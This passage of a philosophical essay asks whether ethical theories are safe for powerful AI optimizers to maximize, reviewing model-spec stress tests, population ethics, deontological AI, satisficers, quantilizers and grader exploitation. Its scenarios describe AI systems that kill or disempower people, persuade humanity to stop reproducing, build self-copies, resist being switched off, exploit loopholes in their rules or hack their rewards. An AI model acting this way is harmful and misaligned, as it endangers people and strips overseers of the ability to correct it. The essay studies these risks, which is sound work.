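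If the list were finite, and every goal that became fatal stayed fatal at higher levels, the stronger claim would follow, because we could take the highest of the individual levels. But that claim would be of little use to someone working with a particular goal, which might become fatal at a far lower level. The assumption that danger persists can also fail, as it does for an agent that follows A and gains access to a.

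The weak version is about unlimited power, so it resembles the philosopher's standard of getting every possible case right. It doesn't give the level of power at which an objective becomes dangerous, which someone would need to know to judge whether the objective is safe for a particular machine. Kovarik and colleagues point out that the weak version could be true even if nobody can ever build an agent powerful enough to cause extinction. A theory could then have a catastrophic maximum in principle and still be safe to maximize with any power anyone will actually have.

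A mathematical model may be unable to settle which real objectives are dangerous. Kovarik and colleagues list features that a model needs to be informative about the argument. For example, it must let the agent take apart nearly anything, and it can't treat human concepts as basic ingredients. They dismiss a model with two actions labelled "help" and "harm", and the example of the five outcomes fails for the same reason, since it stipulates what each outcome is worth. That example proves that the two tests can disagree, but it doesn't show how often they do. Kovarik and colleagues suspect that a model with all the necessary features would be too complex for anyone to analyse rigorously, while experiments might require building increasingly powerful AI.

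### Industrialized counterexamples

If an optimizer differs from a philosopher only by examining more cases, philosophers could use machines to examine as many. Extreme optimization would then be the method of counterexamples on a much larger scale. Researchers have already tried something similar on the specifications that AI companies publish to describe how their language models should behave.

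Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, started from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in conversations, such as "diplomatic cooperation". They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had three language models write requests that set the paired values against each other. In one request, a user who is about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve IT costs, with no caveats. The models also wrote biased versions of each request, in which the user clearly favoured one value. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios.

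Twelve models from four companies then answered the requests, and another model scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each value. In a varied subset of 300,000 scenarios, the models' answers differed substantially in more than 70,000.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether disagreement between models pointed to faults in a specification by having three models judge whether answers from five OpenAI models complied with OpenAI's own document. A majority of the judges found fault with all five answers in 0.7 percent of the scenarios where the five models disagreed least and 9.7 percent of those where they disagreed most. If five quite different answers all seem to violate a document, perhaps no answer could satisfy it. One conflict was between assuming that users have good intentions and avoiding information that might help someone do harm. A model broke one of these principles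 whether it answered or refused a risky but possibly legitimate research question.

Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, object that disagreement between models is an unreliable sign of a faulty document. Models may disagree because their developers trained them differently, and a real contradiction goes unnoticed if every model resolves it the same way. Xie and colleagues therefore had a model check the text itself. They divided OpenAI's document into 405 rules and grouped related ones. A model then searched for concrete situations in which two rules of equal authority applied and no response could satisfy both. It reported 13 conflicts, five of which the researchers confirmed. In one of these, a user asks the model to add comments to code that contains a syntax error and to return only the code. One rule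 requires the model to leave everything else unchanged, and another requires code that runs.

*By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) applies a similar idea to law by comparing how different models translate legal provisions into formal rules. It presents 148 edge cases across ten provisions. One clause of the European Union's AI Act concerns systems that infer race from people's faces. Four of eight models interpreted it as exempting any use by law enforcement, while the other four interpreted it as exempting such use only if the data had been lawfully acquired.

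All of these searches look for conflicts or ambiguities within a text. This is easier than looking for counterexamples, because anyone can see that two rules conflict without deciding which should take priority. But consistency is a low standard for an ethical theory. "Maximize total pleasure" is a single rule and can't conflict with another, so a check like Xie and colleagues' would find nothing wrong with it.

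Drucker and Mahowald (2026) come much closer to the philosophical method in *The Counterexample Game*. They gave language models simple definitions of 20 concepts, including lying, cheating, consenting and forgiving. One copy of a model proposed a counterexample, another revised the definition, and the process repeated. Some of the early counterexamples were good. For example, a model challenged the definition of a game as an activity done for fun by describing a stressed professional poker player who isn't enjoying himself.

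When three models took turns for 50 rounds, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, mostly by adding special cases, but its rated accuracy stopped improving after the second round. The share of counterexamples that the judge, Claude Opus 4.5, accepted as valid fell from 48 to 9 percent. The judge was probably too lenient, since on a sample of 60 counterexamples from earlier rounds played by Opus alone, it accepted 60 percent, while five human philosophers and linguists accepted 32 percent on average.

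These models date from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger ones now exist. Drucker and Mahowald also tested definitions rather than theories of right and wrong, and didn't have people play the same game for comparison. Models can be useful even if few of their counterexamples are valid, as long as people can check them, since one valid counterexample is enough to refute a definition. Invalid counterexamples do more damage when nobody checks them and the next model revises the definition to fit them. This is the overfitting Williamson describes, but it happens faster than it could among any group of philosophers.

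### Could a search certify a maximum?

Finding a counterexample shows that a theory has a fault, but failing to find one is much weaker evidence that the theory is safe to maximize. If 300,000 randomly chosen cases revealed no errors, we could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 1 in 100,000 cases of that kind contained one. But suppose a theory ranks a trillion outcomes and makes a terrible mistake about only one of them, which it puts first. The chance that a random sample of 300,000 includes that outcome is about 1 in 3.3 million, whereas a perfect optimizer that can reach it will choose it every time.

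Testers would do better to search for the theory's maximum directly. Certifying safety is in one respect easier than ruling out counterexamples, because once we know which outcome the theory ranks highest, we only have to judge that one. For example, we could certify A for someone who can reach all five outcomes by judging a alone. In a simple model such as Neth's world of happiness and beauty, we can even calculate the maximum. The real feasible set is far harder to describe, though, and the tester has to search it at least as thoroughly as the agent will. We would also have to certify the theory again whenever the agent gains a new option that the theory ranks higher.

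Someone also has to judge the highest-ranked outcome, which is likely to be strange. Language models are doubtful judges even of familiar cases. In Zhang and colleagues' study, pairs of judges agreed on compliance only 68 to 77 percent of the time. One judge approved a homeschooling plan because it contained no false statements, while another condemned it for leaving out evolution and climate change.

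The wording of a question can matter as much as the choice of judge. Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, re-examined a report that one OpenAI model gave more utilitarian answers than another to the trolley problem, in which diverting a runaway trolley kills one person but saves several. The apparent difference arose because the seemingly less utilitarian model refused to answer when asked "Should I...?". When the question was reworded, for example to ask whether diverting the trolley was morally permissible, all four models he tested converged on the utilitarian answer.

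More agreement wouldn't necessarily mean better judgement. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) recommends using judges from different companies, because models from the same family share biases and may agree on one reading of an ambiguous text. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) describes a model whose moral verdicts became more consistent after training that rewarded the quality of its arguments. The model also became more likely to accept whatever framing a user offered, and it got worse at identifying the morals of fables.

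Human judges have similar weaknesses, and a long search makes it more likely that they will approve a bad outcome. Suppose a panel correctly rejects 99 percent of bad outcomes, with independent errors, and programmers keep revising an objective until the panel approves of its maximum. If the first 1,000 maxima are all bad, the chance that the panel approves at least one of them is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99 percent. The programmers would then be selecting for the panel's mistakes, much as the foundation in the earlier example selected for errors in its estimates when it funded the charity with the highest one.

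## Accepting a repugnant implication and acting on it

When a philosopher accepts a repugnant implication, usually nothing else happens. Yew-Kwang Ng accepts the repugnant conclusion, and the world has no more people in it as a result. An agent with enough power could act on the same belief. This difference suggests a practical argument that extreme optimization does demand something new of an ethical theory:

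- (1) People who hold a flawed theory rarely follow it into extreme cases, because they lack the power, and because common sense, the law and other people stop them.
- (2) A powerful optimizer may lack these checks.
- (3) So an implication that a philosopher could accept on paper, or set aside as far-fetched, becomes a policy.
- (4) So a theory meant for such an optimizer must meet a higher standard, and must meet it before anyone builds the optimizer.

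The effective altruism movement, whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers, provides some evidence for (1). McLaughlin observes in *The train to crazy town* that many members reason like utilitarians but temper the theory with judgement when they act. The law is another check, since we don't allow elected officials to maximize expected value without constraint, as Barrington (2023) points out in *Absolutist AI*.

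In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro (2024) states (2) almost outright. He suspects that if average people learned that their favourite theory condoned a risk of human extinction, they would take this as strong evidence against that version of the theory. He says we can't rely on an AI to do the same, because common sense, uncertainty and social pressure may not restrain it as they restrain us. This is enough for (2), which doesn't require the stronger claim that an AI will lack common sense.

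An obvious objection to (1) is that people have acted on theories on an enormous scale. In the twentieth century, American states sterilized more than 60,000 people under eugenic laws, and the Supreme Court upheld compulsory sterilization in 1927. The law was supposed to be one of the checks, but here states used it to carry out the theory. The example is mixed evidence about ethical theories, since eugenicists also had false beliefs about heredity. Still, it suggests that the higher standard in (4) should apply to any theory that a government might adopt, so the standard isn't new. The states eventually repealed their laws, but machines might make errors harder to undo, as with the Golem Genie, which no one can ever correct.

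### Being right on paper

*The train to crazy town* illustrates (3) with an example from the philosopher Thomas Hurka. A button has a 51 percent chance of doubling all the utility in existence and a 49 percent chance of destroying everything. Each press multiplies expected utility by 1.02, so someone who maximizes expected utility should keep pressing it for as long as the world survives. After ten presses, expected utility is 22 percent higher, but the chance that anything still exists is about 1 in 840. A philosopher can defend pressing the button without ever having one, but an agent that had one and followed the theory would keep pressing it.

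As with Goodhart effects, acting on a false theory makes the error more dangerous, but the theory was already false. So (3) can't give a new reason to think a theory is false.

Acting on a theory can require more confidence than accepting it. Suppose that someone is 90 percent sure of a theory, and that installing it in a powerful machine would gain 1 unit of value if the theory is true and lose 100 if it is false. The expected result is 0.9 − 10, or a loss of 9.1 units. That person is easily confident enough to publish a defence of the theory, but not nearly confident enough to install it. Similarly, a surgeon should be surer of a diagnosis before amputating a leg than before prescribing an aspirin.

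D'Alessandro points out that besides the theory itself, we would have to trust the process that installed it, the AI's ability to apply it, and the AI's approximations where it can't apply it directly. If we are 90 percent sure of each of these, and they are independent, we should be only about 66 percent sure of all four together.

Barrington adds that a terrible plan is evidence that something has gone wrong. Suppose we initially put the chance that we would want an AI to kill millions of innocent people at one in a million, and the chance that a fault would make it plan to do so anyway at one in a thousand. If we then discover that it plans to kill them, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that it is faulty. A true theory could therefore require an act that we should still prevent, because we would have no good way to tell that case from the far more common case of a faulty AI.

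Some people would refuse to act on a moral theory even if they knew it was true. D'Alessandro cites a passage in which Bostrom supposes that hedonistic consequentialism is correct and that an AI could turn all human matter into hedonium. Bostrom is inclined to set aside a small part of the universe for human beings anyway, and admits that this means not always putting morality first. D'Alessandro also cites Bernard Williams, who imagined wise and benevolent aliens concluding that things would never improve here until they removed us. Williams thought we would be right to resist, out of something like loyalty to humanity. This response isn't available to anyone who thinks the true moral theory specifies what we have most reason to do, all things considered.

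### Bostrom's deadline

The final chapter of *Superintelligence* has a section called "Philosophy with a deadline", in which Bostrom considers leaving philosophical questions for later, more capable minds. *Superintelligence 29*, a reading guide to the chapter, summarizes his reasoning. A discovery makes an answer available sooner than it otherwise would be. For many questions in mathematics and philosophy, having the answer sooner hardly matters, and future people or machines will probably be better at finding it. For others, such as how to make AI safe, a late answer may be useless, so we should work on those first.

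This supports the last part of (4), but it also implies that moral philosophers should put off most of their subject. They can take centuries to decide whether the repugnant conclusion is true, unless somebody has to build an answer into a machine that nobody can correct afterwards. If people keep the ability to correct the machine, they mainly need to know which mistakes would be irreversible. A charity that divides its budget according to a wrong theory can replace the theory next year, but nobody could correct a theory that had led to extinction.

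People may also be able to postpone the deadline. One reader of the guide thought the ideal response would be to slow all scientific progress until philosophy caught up. The guide also cites the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who took the opposite view and compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His comparison has become much less persuasive as AI has advanced.

Leaving the questions to AI may not help with all of them. McLaughlin says that even the smartest AI couldn't remove the logical contradictions in population ethics. At most, it could recommend which unwelcome implication to accept.

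### Cowen's impossibility theorem

The economist Tyler Cowen found a contradiction of this kind without imagining a machine. Cowen (1996), in *What Do We Learn from the Repugnant Conclusion?*, considers theories that rank societies by combining several values, such as utility, culture and dignity. He proves that no such theory can satisfy four axioms:

- Universal domain: the theory ranks all possible outcomes.
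- Value of total utility: more total utility makes an outcome better in at least one respect.
- Value pluralism: no single value can outweigh all the others, however they are distributed, just by being present in a large enough quantity.
- Nonvanishing value: a very large addition to a value never becomes almost worthless.

To see the conflict, suppose society A has very little culture or dignity and society B has a lot of both. If value pluralism holds, then in some such cases no amount of added utility makes A better than B, so there is a limit to how good utility can make A. A's value keeps rising with each addition of utility but never passes this limit, so the increases must eventually shrink toward zero. Even enormous additions of utility are then worth almost nothing, which violates the last axiom.

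Suppose that total utility U contributes 100 × U/(U + 1,000) points to a society's value. The contribution never reaches 100, so utility can't outweigh everything else. But at U = 99,000 it is already 99 points, and doubling U adds only about half a point. No further increase in utility could make up for losing one point of value from culture.

A limit like this also makes the value of a life depend on how many others exist. A community with 1,000 units of utility contributes 50 points if it is alone in the universe. If astronomers discovered planets whose inhabitants had 99,000 units between them, the community would add only about 0.01 points to the total. Cowen objects that people here could lose nearly all their value because of a mistake in the census or the discovery of extraterrestrials.

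He considers nonvanishing value the weakest axiom, but doubts that dropping it in population ethics would be enough, because the same conflict arises in cases that don't involve creating lives. In his Paradox of the Chairs, a very large number of people already lead happy lives, and a windfall could make twenty million of them fantastically happy. Making every chair in the world very slightly more comfortable would produce more total utility. In another case, Prometheus faces 200 million years of torture, but if the population is large enough, slightly less comfortable chairs are worse.

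Cowen deliberately ignores feasibility because he wants to know which society we would prefer if both were possible. The problem he finds therefore doesn't depend on what anyone has the power to do, and no theory of this kind can meet a standard that forbids all repugnant implications. He concludes that philosophers shouldn't treat counterexamples as "knockdown arguments" and should instead ask which theory has the least unappetizing implications. We should judge the theory we give a machine in much the same way, but pay special attention to the implications the machine could act on.

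His theorem is less surprising than those of Arrhenius, because value pluralism and nonvanishing value almost directly contradict each other. But later work supports his suspicion that repairs will fail. Spears and Stefánsson (2021), in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*, examine theories that avoid the repugnant conclusion by making the value of an extra life depend on population size. They find that, under plausible assumptions about the number and well-being of past and future people, these theories have implications that should seem just as repugnant to opponents of the total view.

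### Refusing to rank everything

McLaughlin builds on Cowen's theorem and argues that the problem affects nearly every systematic theory that gives weight to utility. *The train to crazy town* gives a recipe for producing examples, which starts with an easy choice between two options and adds a huge number of tiny benefits to the worse one. Eventually either the benefits outweigh everything else or further benefits stop mattering. The additions can be pleasures, extra years of life or small probabilities. The essay compares this recipe to Zagzebski's for Gettier cases.

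McLaughlin's solution is to give up universal domain. Some values are not comparable, so past a certain point neither option is better, and people have to use judgement that no general principle can replace. Utilitarianism would still be a useful model for choices such as which charity to support, where the differences between options are large and measurable. In 1996 Cowen called this move "a surrender". But when he later interviewed the philosopher William MacAskill, he suggested that utilitarianism might be only a "mid-scale theory", useful for judging rent control but not for comparing humanity with the whole of nature.

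This solution suits people better than machines. D'Alessandro argues that a morally aligned AI must be able to evaluate almost any action open to it. Suppose it judges action A good and B bad, but its moral theory doesn't cover C or D. If it chooses among all four on some other basis, morality no longer guides it. If it sticks to A, it may miss a much better option. McLaughlin would have a person use judgement here, but a machine needs a policy. It also needs one for the comparisons that Eckersley would leave undecided.

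The practical argument adds to Cowen's theorem because a philosopher can decline to compare two populations, but an agent that could create either of them will do something. However, the agent only needs a way to choose among the options it will actually have, not a complete ranking.

### Oesterheld's opposite conclusion

The argument so far treats powerful machines as a reason to take intuitions about extreme cases more seriously. Caspar Oesterheld, in an essay on the website Reducing Suffering, draws nearly the opposite conclusion. A machine needs a precise theory, and he thinks this forces us to discard many intuitions that get in the way of a coherent one. For example, people distinguish an act's direct consequences from its indirect ones, but he doubts that anyone can define this distinction for a mind that may not think in causal chains.

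Oesterheld recommends preference utilitarianism. He notices that critics of an ethical theory for machines usually argue that applying it consistently would lead to an outcome nobody wants. A preference utilitarian can easily reply that if nobody wants the outcome, the machine won't bring it about. If people don't want to live in a perfect world, or don't want doctors to kill one patient and use the organs to save others, the machine will respect those preferences.

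The reply fails against a machine like Muehlhauser and Helm's, which changes what people want. Suppose a person's desires have a total strength of 10 units each year, of which 6 are fulfilled and 4 frustrated. Her balance is 2 units a year, or 100 over 50 years. If the machine rewires her to want only what she already has, all 10 units are fulfilled each year, for a total of 500. Even if she objects strongly beforehand, by this count the machine should go ahead unless her objection counts for more than 400 units, which is the total strength of her desires over 40 years.

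Counting only the desires people have now would prevent this, but a theory that never counted any others would ignore everyone born later and anyone who changes her mind for good reasons. If later desires count too, the machine may be able to change them without surgery. D'Alessandro imagines an AI that opposes procreation and convinces a small group of leaders, who then persuade or coerce everyone else. If the AI changed enough minds, nobody could object that people don't want extinction.

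Oesterheld also takes an unusually broad view of what has preferences. He thinks humans have stronger preferences than mice, mice have stronger ones than bacteria, and even inanimate objects may have some. Earth has roughly 10^30 bacteria, or more than 10^20 for each human. If one bacterium's preferences counted for a billionth of a billionth as much as a person's, bacteria would still outweigh humanity by more than 100 to 1. Cowen's problem arises again here, this time with a real large number, so an outcome that no human wants could score very well.

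The need for precision is also a weak reason to discard an intuition. A distinction can matter even if it is hard to define, as Yudkowsky's example of poisonous molecules shows. Oesterheld admits that preferences still need a simple definition, but he doesn't discard them for that reason.

### Whether rules are safer

Rule-based theories might seem to avoid these problems, since a rule against killing gives an agent nothing to maximize. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a literature review, reports that researchers count precise guidance and ease of implementation among deontology's advantages, and rigidity and conflicts between rules among its drawbacks. Developers can influence which kind of theory a language model professes, though the model may not act on it. In sample answers from *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026), a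 model trained on deontological answers about harassment agreed that it had duties it must uphold regardless of the consequences, while a model trained on consequentialist answers responded that this depended on the results.

Oesterheld opposes building deontological machines. He argues that the people a machine affects care about what happens to them, not about the machine's intentions, just as nobody cares whether a thunderstorm has good intentions. This is a good reason for engineers to judge a machine by its effects. But it doesn't follow that the machine should judge its own acts that way, because a machine that follows rules might have better effects.

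D'Alessandro doubts that it would. Many deontologists hold that the reasons against harming people are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting them. Suppose harms count ten times as much as benefits, and a typical life contains 80 units of good and 10 of bad. Creating that life then scores 80 − 100 = −20, so having children would be wrong even though their lives would be very good. D'Alessandro finds other arguments for the same conclusion, including some philosophers' argument that procreation imposes serious harms on people who never consented to them.

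An AI that believed this might simply refuse to help anyone have children. On the usual understanding, deontological rules apply to each agent's own acts, so they don't require anyone to kill parents to stop them from having children. But D'Alessandro describes two ways the AI could still be dangerous. If it expected people to use it to fill the galaxy with new minds, and tried to minimize its own future wrongdoing, painlessly killing 10 billion people now would seem much better to it than helping to create 10^23 later. Or it might obey every rule and merely try to persuade us to stop reproducing.

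He also considers the view that harms to different people can't be added together, so that a million deaths are no worse than one. Some defenders of this view recommend choosing whom to save by a weighted lottery. If an AI had to choose between human extinction and the death of half the population, such a lottery would carry a one-in-three chance of extinction.

One reply is that deontologists can reject the conclusion about children. In a related argument, Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill reason that almost everything we do affects who will be born and so causes countless future harms, and that deontologists should therefore do as little as possible. *Deontology, the Paralysis Argument and altruistic longtermism* argues that deontologists are committed to this only if they are committed to opposing procreation, which most of them aren't. D'Alessandro thinks that Charlotte Unruh has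 answered Mogensen and MacAskill. In her view, causing harm is no worse than allowing it if the act doesn't raise anyone's risk of suffering harm. A philosopher can add this qualification, but it helps with a machine only if the programmers remember to include it.

The scenario in which the AI kills everyone also depends on reading its rules as an instruction to minimize its lifetime total of wrong acts. An AI that follows this instruction is still an optimizer, with an objective stated in terms of rules. If the rule is simply "don't kill anyone now", the AI has no total to reduce, so it can't justify killing today as a way to avoid more wrong acts later. D'Alessandro accepts that the rules can be read this way, though several deontologists defend the lifetime reading. In a reply to readers of an earlier version, D'Alessandro agreed that a powerful AI might exploit the wording of its rules,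 but stressed that its behaviour depends on more than that wording.

Barrington argues for absolute prohibitions. An AI could believe that a population of happier and more efficient beings would be better than humanity and still refuse to replace us, because it has a duty not to kill. Nobody would have to give it false beliefs about value. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) similarly proposes that all AI systems share a set of constraints, whatever goals their owners give them. For example, a robot told to keep a house clean would not be allowed to do so by eliminating the people who live there.

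The main technical difficulty is how a rule against killing should handle risk. If the rule forbids any chance of killing, an AI can do almost nothing, since even driving to a shop might kill someone. D'Alessandro objects that if the rule forbids only chances above some limit, it doesn't help the AI choose between two forbidden acts, such as causing a thousand deaths and causing extinction.

Barrington proposes calculating how seriously each act is expected to violate the AI's duties, rounding the result, and letting ordinary value decide between acts with the same rounded result. Suppose the AI rounds expected deaths to the nearest 0.01. A drive with a 1 in 10 million chance of killing one person rounds to zero, so the AI may go if the trip is worthwhile. An act with the same chance of killing a billion people has 100 expected deaths, so the AI must avoid it if it can. If the AI has to choose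 between a thousand deaths and extinction, it will choose the thousand deaths.

An optimizer could exploit the rounding by dividing a dangerous plan into small steps. If a thousand acts each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing someone, each risk rounds to zero, but together the acts have a 63 percent chance of killing at least one person. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the AI takes more risks. Other loopholes would remain. For example, Barrington warns that an AI forbidden to kill might make people miserable enough to kill themselves.

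Persuasion is harder to exclude. If an AI convinces everyone to stop having children, humanity ends without anyone dying any sooner, so a rule against killing doesn't apply. A rule against manipulation might, but D'Alessandro doubts anyone can draw a clear line between manipulation and very skilful honest argument. A rule against all persuasion would also stop the AI from telling a smoker to quit.

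## Whether the demand falls on the theory or on the agent

Suppose a utilitarian doctor in a crowded emergency ward calculates, before each treatment, which use of her next ten minutes would do the most good. If the calculations take so long that several patients die who would have lived had she followed the hospital's ordinary rules, her own theory implies that she should have followed the rules.

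Philosophers explain this by distinguishing a criterion of rightness, which specifies what makes acts right, from a decision procedure, which is a method of choosing. R. Eugene Bales drew the distinction in 1971 to defend act utilitarianism against the complaint that nobody can calculate the consequences of every act. The "sophisticated consequentialist" that Peter Railton described in 1984 accepts a consequentialist criterion but relies on habit, affection or rules whenever these lead to better results. Hare's utilitarian similarly chooses principles by critical thinking and then mostly follows them.

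An agent that searches for whatever scores highest on a theory is using the theory as a decision procedure. This suggests a third position on extreme optimization, on which the trouble comes from maximizing:

- (1) A moral theory is a criterion of rightness and doesn't require anyone to search for the option that scores highest on it.
- (2) The disasters that alignment researchers describe happen because an agent does search in this way.
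- (3) If searching in this way has terrible results, the theory itself condemns it.
- (4) So the remedy is to design an agent that chooses differently, and the theory can stay as it is.

Neth gives some support to (3). He argues that true value is usually too complicated to write down, so anyone who maximizes something maximizes a proxy. He concludes that consequentialist decision procedures are often self-defeating in the long run, and applies this to effective altruism and cost-benefit analysis. Suppose a machine maximizes its estimate of welfare, and the estimate is sound 90 percent of the time. If it gains 100 units when the estimate is sound and loses 1,000 when it isn't, its expected result is a loss of 10 units. A utilitarian should prefer a machine that follows rules and reliably gains 60.

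But (3) doesn't help with the universe of tiny blissful minds, because that result is the best one according to hedonism. A hedonist can consistently advise everyone against calculating, but if somebody calculated anyway and succeeded, the hedonist would have to say that things had turned out as well as they could. Her advice also depends on how reliable the machine is. In the example above, utilitarianism favours building the maximizer if the estimate is sound more than about 96.4 percent of the time.

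### Settling for enough

The simplest alternative to maximizing is satisficing, or accepting any option that is good enough. Yudkowsky uses his cauldron story to show why this is harder than it sounds. Suppose a full cauldron scores 1 and anything less scores 0, so the machine gains nothing from extra water. It calculates that pouring in four buckets has a 99.9 percent chance of filling it. If the machine also builds copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron, in case one of them breaks or somebody removes water, the chance rises to 99.99 percent. That raises its expected score from 0.999 to 0.9999, so it builds the copies.

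This machine's objective is modest, but the machine still maximizes the probability of achieving it. Eckersley thinks designers could probably avoid the problem by rounding the probability or by adding a small penalty for extra actions and resources. A penalty of 0.001 for building the copies would outweigh the gain of 0.0009. The penalty must cover the right things, however. When the programmers in Yudkowsky's story forbid the machine to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it uses its allowance to build other machines, which flood the room.

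A genuine satisficer would accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999. If flooding the room and not flooding it both pass, it has no reason to prefer or reject either. Yudkowsky points out that another part of the machine that does rank plans, such as a component that tries to save disk space, may then make the choice. The satisficer might also accept a plan to fill the cauldron by building a second machine that maximizes.

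### Choosing at random from the best ordinary plans

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more precise way of accepting less than the highest possible score. Her "quantilizer", which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes, starts with a range of ordinary plans, such as those a person might carry out, weighted by how likely the person is to choose them. It ranks these by expected score and picks one at random from the top 1 percent, or some other fraction.

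Suppose there are a million equally likely plans, and the one with the highest score would cause a disaster nobody has thought of. A maximizer would certainly pick that plan, while someone choosing at random would have a 1 in a million chance of picking it. A quantilizer that picks at random from the top 10,000 plans has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Restricting the choice to the top hundredth makes each remaining plan 100 times as likely, so it can raise the probability of any disaster by at most a factor of 100. Taylor proved the same limit for expected harm in general. Unlike a patch, this limit works even if nobody can describe the disaster.

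Carey (2019), in *When to use quantilization*, explains why a penalty for unusual plans doesn't give the same protection. An agent that maximizes its score minus such a penalty still tends to settle on one plan, and that plan may do unlimited hidden harm. Carey adds that maximizing can be better than quantilizing if hidden harms are limited. If hidden harms and benefits are both unlimited, only imitating ordinary behaviour keeps the guarantee, because a quantilizer might discard the rare plans whose hidden benefits make ordinary behaviour acceptable overall.

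The guarantee also weakens with repetition. An agent that takes a 1 in 10,000 risk on each of 5,000 independent occasions has about a 39 percent chance of at least one disaster. MIRI acknowledges that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games and in settings where ordinary actions tend to have very good or very bad expected results.

Someone must also supply the ordinary plans that a quantilizer chooses from. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) examines a related method, in which developers keep a language model close to a base model while training it for high scores. If the base model has learned to imitate a trusted person, it must give some probability to acts the person would never choose, because its training data isn't enough to rule them out. Suppose the person would choose a terrible plan once in a billion occasions, but the imitator gives it a probability of 1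 in 20,000. A quantilizer that uses the imitator's top 1 percent could then choose the plan as often as once in 200 occasions. If it used the person's actual probabilities, the limit would be once in 10 million.

According to *MONA* (2025), which compares ways to prevent reward hacking, it is hard to assess what counts as "good enough". The LessWrong reference page *Quantilization* describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

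Quantilizing would also change which theories are good to install. In the earlier example with five outcomes, theory A put the best outcome first and reversed the order of the rest, while theory B put the worst first and ranked the rest correctly. Suppose all five outcomes are equally ordinary and the agent picks at random from a theory's top three. It averages 6 with B (from 0, 10 and 8) and about 4.7 with A (from 10, 0 and 4). B is dangerous to maximize, but it is the better theory for this more cautious agent. B also ranks fewer pairs incorrectly, so the agent's caution here brings the practical standard closer to the philosopher's.

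### Stopping when things get worse

Neth considers three remedies for the problem of proxies and finds serious problems with all of them. One is to require only that an agent's preferences be coherent, for example that it prefer A to C if it prefers A to B and B to C. But an AI with coherent preferences could still want to kill everyone.

Another approach is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that, given Compactness, an agent will approach the best feasible state if its proxy always tracks the features that currently matter most and least relative to the resources they use, while the agent holds the others fixed. The agent then keeps trading less important features for more important ones. To use this method, designers would have to measure every feature and know how much it matters, which they usually can't do.

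The third remedy, which Neth calls "chill optimization", requires only that people can tell whether things are getting better or worse. They let the agent maximize the proxy until things get worse, then stop it and look for a better proxy. In Neth's example, the world starts with 3 units each of happiness and beauty. People who stopped the agent at the peak would get close to the best possible total. If they noticed the fall only when beauty had dropped to 1, the world would already be worse than when it began.

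Neth thinks this could work in public policy, but he warns that harm may appear late and that natural disasters or hostile agents may cause a decline unrelated to the proxy. An AI might also prevent anyone from switching it off. People also need a view about what counts as worse. A hedonist would see happiness keep rising as the world lost its beauty, and so would never stop the agent. Deciding when to stop therefore requires the same judgement about happiness and beauty that a counterexample to hedonism relies on.

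Marklund and colleagues prove a result they call "Goldilocks' Law". Under a fairly weak condition, some proxy and some limited amount of optimization will produce better results than choosing without any information, however little information designers can give an agent about what they value. The theorem establishes that a suitable amount of optimization exists but doesn't give a method for finding it.

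They also argue that an unlimited agent needs so much more information because designers can't just describe one safe outcome, which may be unattainable. If each safe outcome has a 1 in a million chance of being attainable, designers need to describe roughly a million. This calculation assumes that they can't infer anything about the value of other outcomes from the value of one outcome or group of similar outcomes. Moral theorists generally deny that. If hedonism is true, a short formula determines the value of every outcome, although measuring pleasure may still be difficult. The result therefore supports limiting agents mainly if one already thinks that value has no short description.

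### An objective that carries uncertainty

Eckersley considers several responses to Arrhenius's theorems before proposing to leave the agent uncertain about its objective. One is to set an exchange rate between total and average welfare. But if the rate gave them equal influence in a population of 8 billion, the average would have about a thousandth as much influence as the total in a population of 8 trillion equally happy people. Another is to accept one of the unwelcome implications, which he thinks would be irresponsible while people disagree so much about which to accept.

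Besides leaving some comparisons undecided, Eckersley suggests giving each comparison a probability, such as a 70 percent chance that A is better than B. The theorems also limit this approach. In the circle of five comparisons from V to Z, any consistent ranking must violate at least one of the comparisons that Arrhenius's conditions require. The probabilities of violating the five comparisons must therefore add up to at least 100 percent, so at least one must be 20 percent or more. Eckersley proves the corresponding limit for circles of any length.

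He conjectures that this uncertainty would make powerful agents more tolerant. An agent that is certain of an open-ended objective has a reason to disempower anyone who might interfere. An agent with an uncertain objective, he suggests, would disempower only those who probably threatened a wide range of objectives. But an AI that didn't know whether pleasure, knowledge or beauty mattered most could use extra energy and matter to promote any of them, so it might still want ours.

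Uncertainty may also disappear when the agent acts. If an AI multiplies each theory's verdict by its probability and adds the results, it again has a single ranking to maximize. A theory with a probability of 1 percent can then decide the choice, as Greaves and Ord's example showed. Under a safer rule that Eckersley mentions, the AI takes the action most likely to be best only if that action leads the runner-up by some margin, and otherwise asks a person. This protection comes more from the rule for choosing than from the uncertainty.

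### Wanting diamonds and wanting high grades

In *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, Alex Turner argued in 2022 that designers create much of the problem when they build an agent to find whatever plan scores highest with an evaluator. Suppose they want diamonds. They could train one program to grade plans by how many diamonds each would produce, and another to find the plan with the highest grade. The second program searches for high grades, whether a plan gets them by making diamonds or by exploiting a flaw in the grader. If a plan has 20 steps and ten options at each step, there are 10^20 possible plans, and the grader must not greatly overrate any of them.

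Turner thinks agents can keep planning, but he would rather build one that itself values diamonds. Such an agent has no reason to look for a plan that merely seems to produce diamonds, just as someone who wants to be honest gains nothing by fooling a judge of honesty.

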